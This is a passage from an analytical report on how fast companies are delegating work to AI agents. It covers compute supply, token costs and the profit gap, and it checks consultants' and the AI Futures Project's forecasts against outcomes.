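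Even tokens are only a rough guide to demand for chips, because a small model needs much less computing power per token than a large one. Some new users of one company's agent have switched from another's, so they don't add to the total number of users. A 25-fold increase in one agent's users could therefore come with almost any increase in computing demand.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Its estimates of current levels were much less certain. It put the capacity of Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone at between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025, and demand at between 200 million and 4 billion.

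Estimates ranged from demand for computing already being eight times supply to supply being 100 times demand. In the second case, demand would take more than four years to catch up at the assumed growth rates. Epoch AI thought a shortage was likely soon, if it hadn't already begun, and noted that Anthropic had cut some customers' allowances at peak hours.

A shortage would probably raise the price of the best models first. People with ordinary tasks could move to smaller models, and the same chips can run many more agents on those. In a study summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Li estimated that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models, or almost 2 billion on a cheaper one. Li based the estimate on memory shipments, so a lasting shortage of memory chips would limit the number of agents even if processors were plentiful.

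### When a cheaper model is the better buy

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much vendors can charge for ordinary work. In May the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January.

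A small increase in mistakes can erase the saving from a cheaper model. In the buying-guide example, a model with the same success rate and tokens 7.5 times cheaper would cut the cost per guide from $103 to $93. If 45% of its attempts were correct instead of 50%, the cost would return to $103. A cheaper model is most useful where it is nearly as accurate as the expensive one or where mistakes are easy to fix. A company can also use both and reserve the expensive model for difficult cases.

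The future price of running agents also depends on investors. Digiday describes the argument that tokens are cheap today because companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are spending heavily to build capacity, and that they will eventually raise prices to earn a return. A long fall in AI companies' share prices could bring those increases forward by making new data centres harder to finance. But the chips already installed would remain, and if demand fell along with investment, owners with spare capacity and debts to pay might cut their prices instead.

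### Why personal gains don't show up in profits

So far, the financial returns from AI look much smaller than the gains in personal productivity. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. That 37% was about the same as a year earlier, even though a larger share of organisations were using AI agents on a large scale. Only 6% said AI contributed at least 5% of operating profit and brought significant value, and that share was also unchanged.

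The two answers are compatible, because a manager could feel much more productive without being able to find any effect on profit. If AI saves every employee one hour in a 40-hour week, and wages are 30% of a company's costs, the time saved is worth 0.75% of costs. That saving appears in the accounts only if the company uses the hour to produce more or to employ fewer people. The company also has to pay for tokens.

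One explanation for the gap is that companies are slow to reorganise. A company that adopts a major new technology first spends money and staff time on training, better data and new ways of working. These costs count immediately but the benefits come later, so measured productivity dips or stagnates before it rises. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve.

Cisco's experience is an example of the early part of the curve. Business Today reports that when the company tried to rebuild its customer experience division of about 20,000 people around AI, adding AI to existing procedures didn't automatically fix deeper problems. One executive compared the change to "surgery without the drugs". Software projects face a similar obstacle. Agents have greatly increased how much code developers write but have increased finished releases far less.

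In the survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the largest benefits had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This is only a correlation, and the first group had 92 respondents. A company may redesign its work because AI has already proved profitable, or better managers may explain both the redesign and the benefits.

The less optimistic explanation is that much of what people do with AI is worth little to their employer. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. An employee may consider a longer report written in less time with AI a gain, even if nobody needed the extra pages.

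Baslandze and colleagues also found that most firms using AI rent it from outside providers and have invested little in capital of their own. This somewhat weakens the J-curve explanation, in which returns dip at first because firms invest heavily in changes that take time to pay off. A firm that has only bought subscriptions hasn't started such a reorganisation, so it can't be waiting for one to pay off. It might still profit from reorganising later, but its present results reflect shallow use of AI.

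The unchanged 37% is also a crude measure because it counts organisations with any effect on profit, however large or small. If the contribution had risen from 1% to 4% at every one of them, neither the 37% nor the 6% would have changed. Respondents may also find it hard to recognise some benefits as profit. For example, 32% said their organisation had chosen not to buy at least one software product or feature because coding agents could build it in-house. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms' gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, which are harder to trace to AI than a smaller wage bill.

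Slow reorganisation better explains weak returns at organisations that have put agents into production but still send every result through the old approvals. They pay for both the agents and the reviewers, as the insurer in the claims example did before it removed the reviews between steps. For organisations that mostly use AI to draft emails and summarise meetings, the simpler explanation is that these uses add little value, and waiting longer is unlikely to change their profits much.

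## Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Most forecasts of how fast companies will delegate to AI agents are based on recent trends, managers' expectations, or predictions of how capable AI will become. Only a few years of past results are available to check the first two methods.

### Extending the adoption curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of the share of users over time looks like a stretched S. Early on, there are few users for others to learn from. Near the end, few non-users are left. The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, in which the share of users *p* changes at the rate

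*dp*/*dt* = *kp*(1 − *p*),

where *k* sets the speed. On this curve, the odds of being a user, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by the same factor every year.

In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. That raised the odds from 0.37 to 0.67, a factor of 1.8. If the odds kept growing by that factor each year, the share would reach about 55% after one more year and 68% after two. The share of smaller organisations stayed at 22%, so the same method gives a forecast of no growth for them, although their share must have grown in earlier years to reach 22%.

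Two points can't show that adoption follows a logistic curve, because a logistic curve can be fitted to any two points. A straight line fits these two equally well and gives 53% after one year and 66% after two. The logistic forecast also assumes that every large organisation will eventually scale agents. If only 60% ever do, it falls to 50% and 55%.

Small errors in the data can also change the forecasts considerably. Tinkoff and colleagues had 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 points. A true share of 36% would give a two-year forecast of 57%, while 44% would give 78%. The two surveys were also only about ten months apart, and correcting for that raises the forecasts from 55% and 68% to 57% and 72%.

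Another reason to doubt the forecast is that only about a third of large organisations had agents in mid-2026 but were not yet scaling them. For the share scaling agents to reach 68% in two years, most of that group would have to start, unless many organisations with no agents also did. Even a correct forecast would show only how many organisations were scaling agents, not what the agents were allowed to decide.

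### What businesses expected and what happened

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper by Highfill and Samuels, compared businesses' plans to use AI with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. Adoption then outpaced expectations for a while. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

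The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly by industry. Two points is a large error when few businesses use AI. It would have been a third of the total in September 2024, when only about 6% did. Predictions closely matched actual use in late 2025, but that is probably the only full comparison since the Census Bureau changed its question that November.

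A national forecast can be nearly right even when many businesses wrongly predict their own use of AI, because their errors can offset each other. If 3% of businesses abandoned their plans to use AI and another 4% started without having planned to, the total would be off by only 1 percentage point.

Managers have been worse at predicting what AI will do to their organisation. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Some of the expected cuts may have come in the last two months of that year, after the second survey, but that can't explain most of the gap. In 2026, 39% expected cuts in the year ahead. If they overestimate by the same proportion as the previous year's respondents, about 17% will report cuts.

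Job cuts are only loosely related to delegation, because a company can give agents work and keep its staff. But other expectations also seem to have exceeded what has happened so far. According to Quinn's *Will AI Agents Be the Enterprise Disruptor of 2026?*, 69% of 5,000 executives surveyed by DeepL, which sells agents, expected agents to transform their operations in 2026. McKinsey's figures imply that by mid-year, about 28% of organisations using AI had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys covered different people and "transform" is vague.

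Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

### Forecasts from consultants and analysts

This record is a reason to discount the forecasts that managers gave Deloitte for 2028 and 2030. In its survey of US organisations that were at least piloting agents, 31% expected to rebuild at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% within four. The share expecting most of their agents to coordinate across functions was 25% for two years ahead and 58% for four. Yet only 21% considered their processes ready for agents. Deloitte sells help with this kind of reorganisation, so it benefits if companies believe they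 are unprepared for a large change.

Deloitte also found that 61% of respondents expected most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. Overseeing could mean anything from watching every action to checking a weekly sample. A forecast from an earlier Deloitte survey will soon be easier to check. News Anyway reports that 74% of that survey's 3,235 respondents, in 24 countries, expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027.

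The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Its announcement gives no data on cancellations, only a poll of webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested. Even if the forecast is right, delegation could still grow rapidly, because a company that cancels four of ten new projects and puts the other six into use has delegated more work than before.

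Gartner's more ambitious forecast in the same announcement is that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. This will be hard to check because companies don't count their decisions, and the percentage would depend on whether sorting an email is weighted the same as approving a mortgage.

In May 2026 Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents exposed gaps in their governance. A company could demote an agent by requiring approval for actions it used to take alone. If demoting one agent out of hundreds counts, the forecast could come true even while agents' total authority grows. The companies in the earlier failure cases mostly kept their AI and tightened its limits, so demotions will probably be much more common than removals.

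Gartner's other forecasts also depend on definitions. Gartner expects half of organisations to run agents in IT operations with minimal human involvement by 2030, up from almost none in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Gartner* (2026). But in Ivanti's survey, about half of IT professionals said AI already isolated risky devices or adjusted settings by itself, so Gartner must be using a much stricter definition. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. Unless the second definition is much looser, Gartner raised its forecast and brought it forward by more than a year.

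Gartner sells advice to companies that buy software and companies that make it. Forecasts of rapid adoption and of widespread failure can both attract customers, so its commercial interest doesn't consistently favor either kind.

### A forecast of much faster progress

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

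Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times), with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this they inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends, and most of these projections put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the projections rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

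The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts a good deal in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that time, under even their most aggressive model, the acceleration they would infer three months later had less than a 4% chance. All three updates moved in the same direction, which suggests that the earlier forecasts were too cautious, though three updates are a small sample.

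The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November changes went too far, though he also sees a substantial risk of large disruption in 2027. In *AI #194* (2026) he points out that events should come later than even a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the forecasters should therefore lose some credibility but not all of it.

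The AI Futures Project doesn't sell agents, but it wants developers to pause or slow down frontier AI, and an early date makes that case more urgent. Its members may equally want a pause or slowdown because they believe the date. Their forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and AI could become able to do all white-collar work well before companies let it.

### Does capability or organisation set the pace?

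*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

People who expect companies to delegate more as AI improves can argue that better AI removes the obstacles that slow companies down. An agent that is capable enough could document a company's procedures, connect itself to old software and test its own work on past cases. New firms could also build their operations around agents and undercut competitors that still have people approve everything. Habits can also change quickly, as they did in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, though OpenAI makes agents and promotes them harder than most employers do.

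The opposing view is that organisations set the pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that large economic effects will take decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. Jotwell illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and law firms' decisions to adopt the tool. A better model can appear in months without changing how a law firm's partners approve work.

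In a historical parallel, electric motors brought factories their full benefits only after owners had reorganised production around them. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan also argues that slow adoption delays better products, because developers need to learn from real use. According to figures he cites, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

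Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied the argument to particular fields. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes pieces from 2026 arguing that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper, that coding agents won't replace software engineers, and that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Rapid progress could most easily make the last claim out of date. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, the invention stage may be moving faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. That wouldn't refute their argument about adoption, which rests on how organisations work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they announced a book on the subject for 2027, so they too have an interest in the debate.

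The essay *ai is not normal technology* concedes that adoption is slow, especially where safety matters, and that AI can be capable without being reliable. But it rejects the conclusion that AI will therefore resemble earlier technologies.

For ordinary companies, the evidence so far fits the organisational view better. Models improved a great deal in the year to mid-2026, yet the share of smaller organisations scaling agents didn't grow. OpenAI's Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), said some very large companies still have no coding agents. But we would also expect a slow start early in a technology's spread. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes a common sequence in which better capabilities and lower costs come first, then broad adoption, then measurable productivity gains. And nobody has yet seen how companies respond to AI as capable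 as the AI Futures Project expects.

### What to look for in 2027

The most useful evidence would come from a year in which capability and delegation moved at clearly different speeds.

| AI progress in 2027 | Companies give agents much more authority | Companies give agents slightly more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | Favours the capability view | Favours the organisational view |
| Gradual | Suggests organisations had been the limit, but adapt faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect | Weak evidence for either view |

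Timing matters in the first row. If a superhuman researcher arrived in November 2027, most companies would have no time to respond by December, so unchanged approval rules that month would prove little. Slow delegation a year after such a breakthrough would be much stronger evidence. A shortage of computing power could also slow delegation, but that slowdown would support neither view.

Smaller organisations are a good test because many lack the staff to install and supervise agents. If agents become capable enough to do most of that work themselves, the 22% figure should start to rise soon after better models come out. If the pace of adoption depends mainly on how quickly organisations change, growth should stay concentrated in companies that have already redesigned their workflows, and should depend little on when models are released.

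McKinsey's figure for large organisations will be less informative. A rise to 55% would fit either view, because a company can scale agents while people still approve everything they do. Repeating EY's and TCS's questions with the same wording would be more useful. For example, if the share of companies letting agents act without approval in several functions rose from TCS's 10% to 30% in a year, across many industries, it would be hard to argue that organisations can only change slowly. A jump only in insurance claims or software would fit a third possibility, in which bounded competence speeds up delegation in a few fields but changes little elsewhere.
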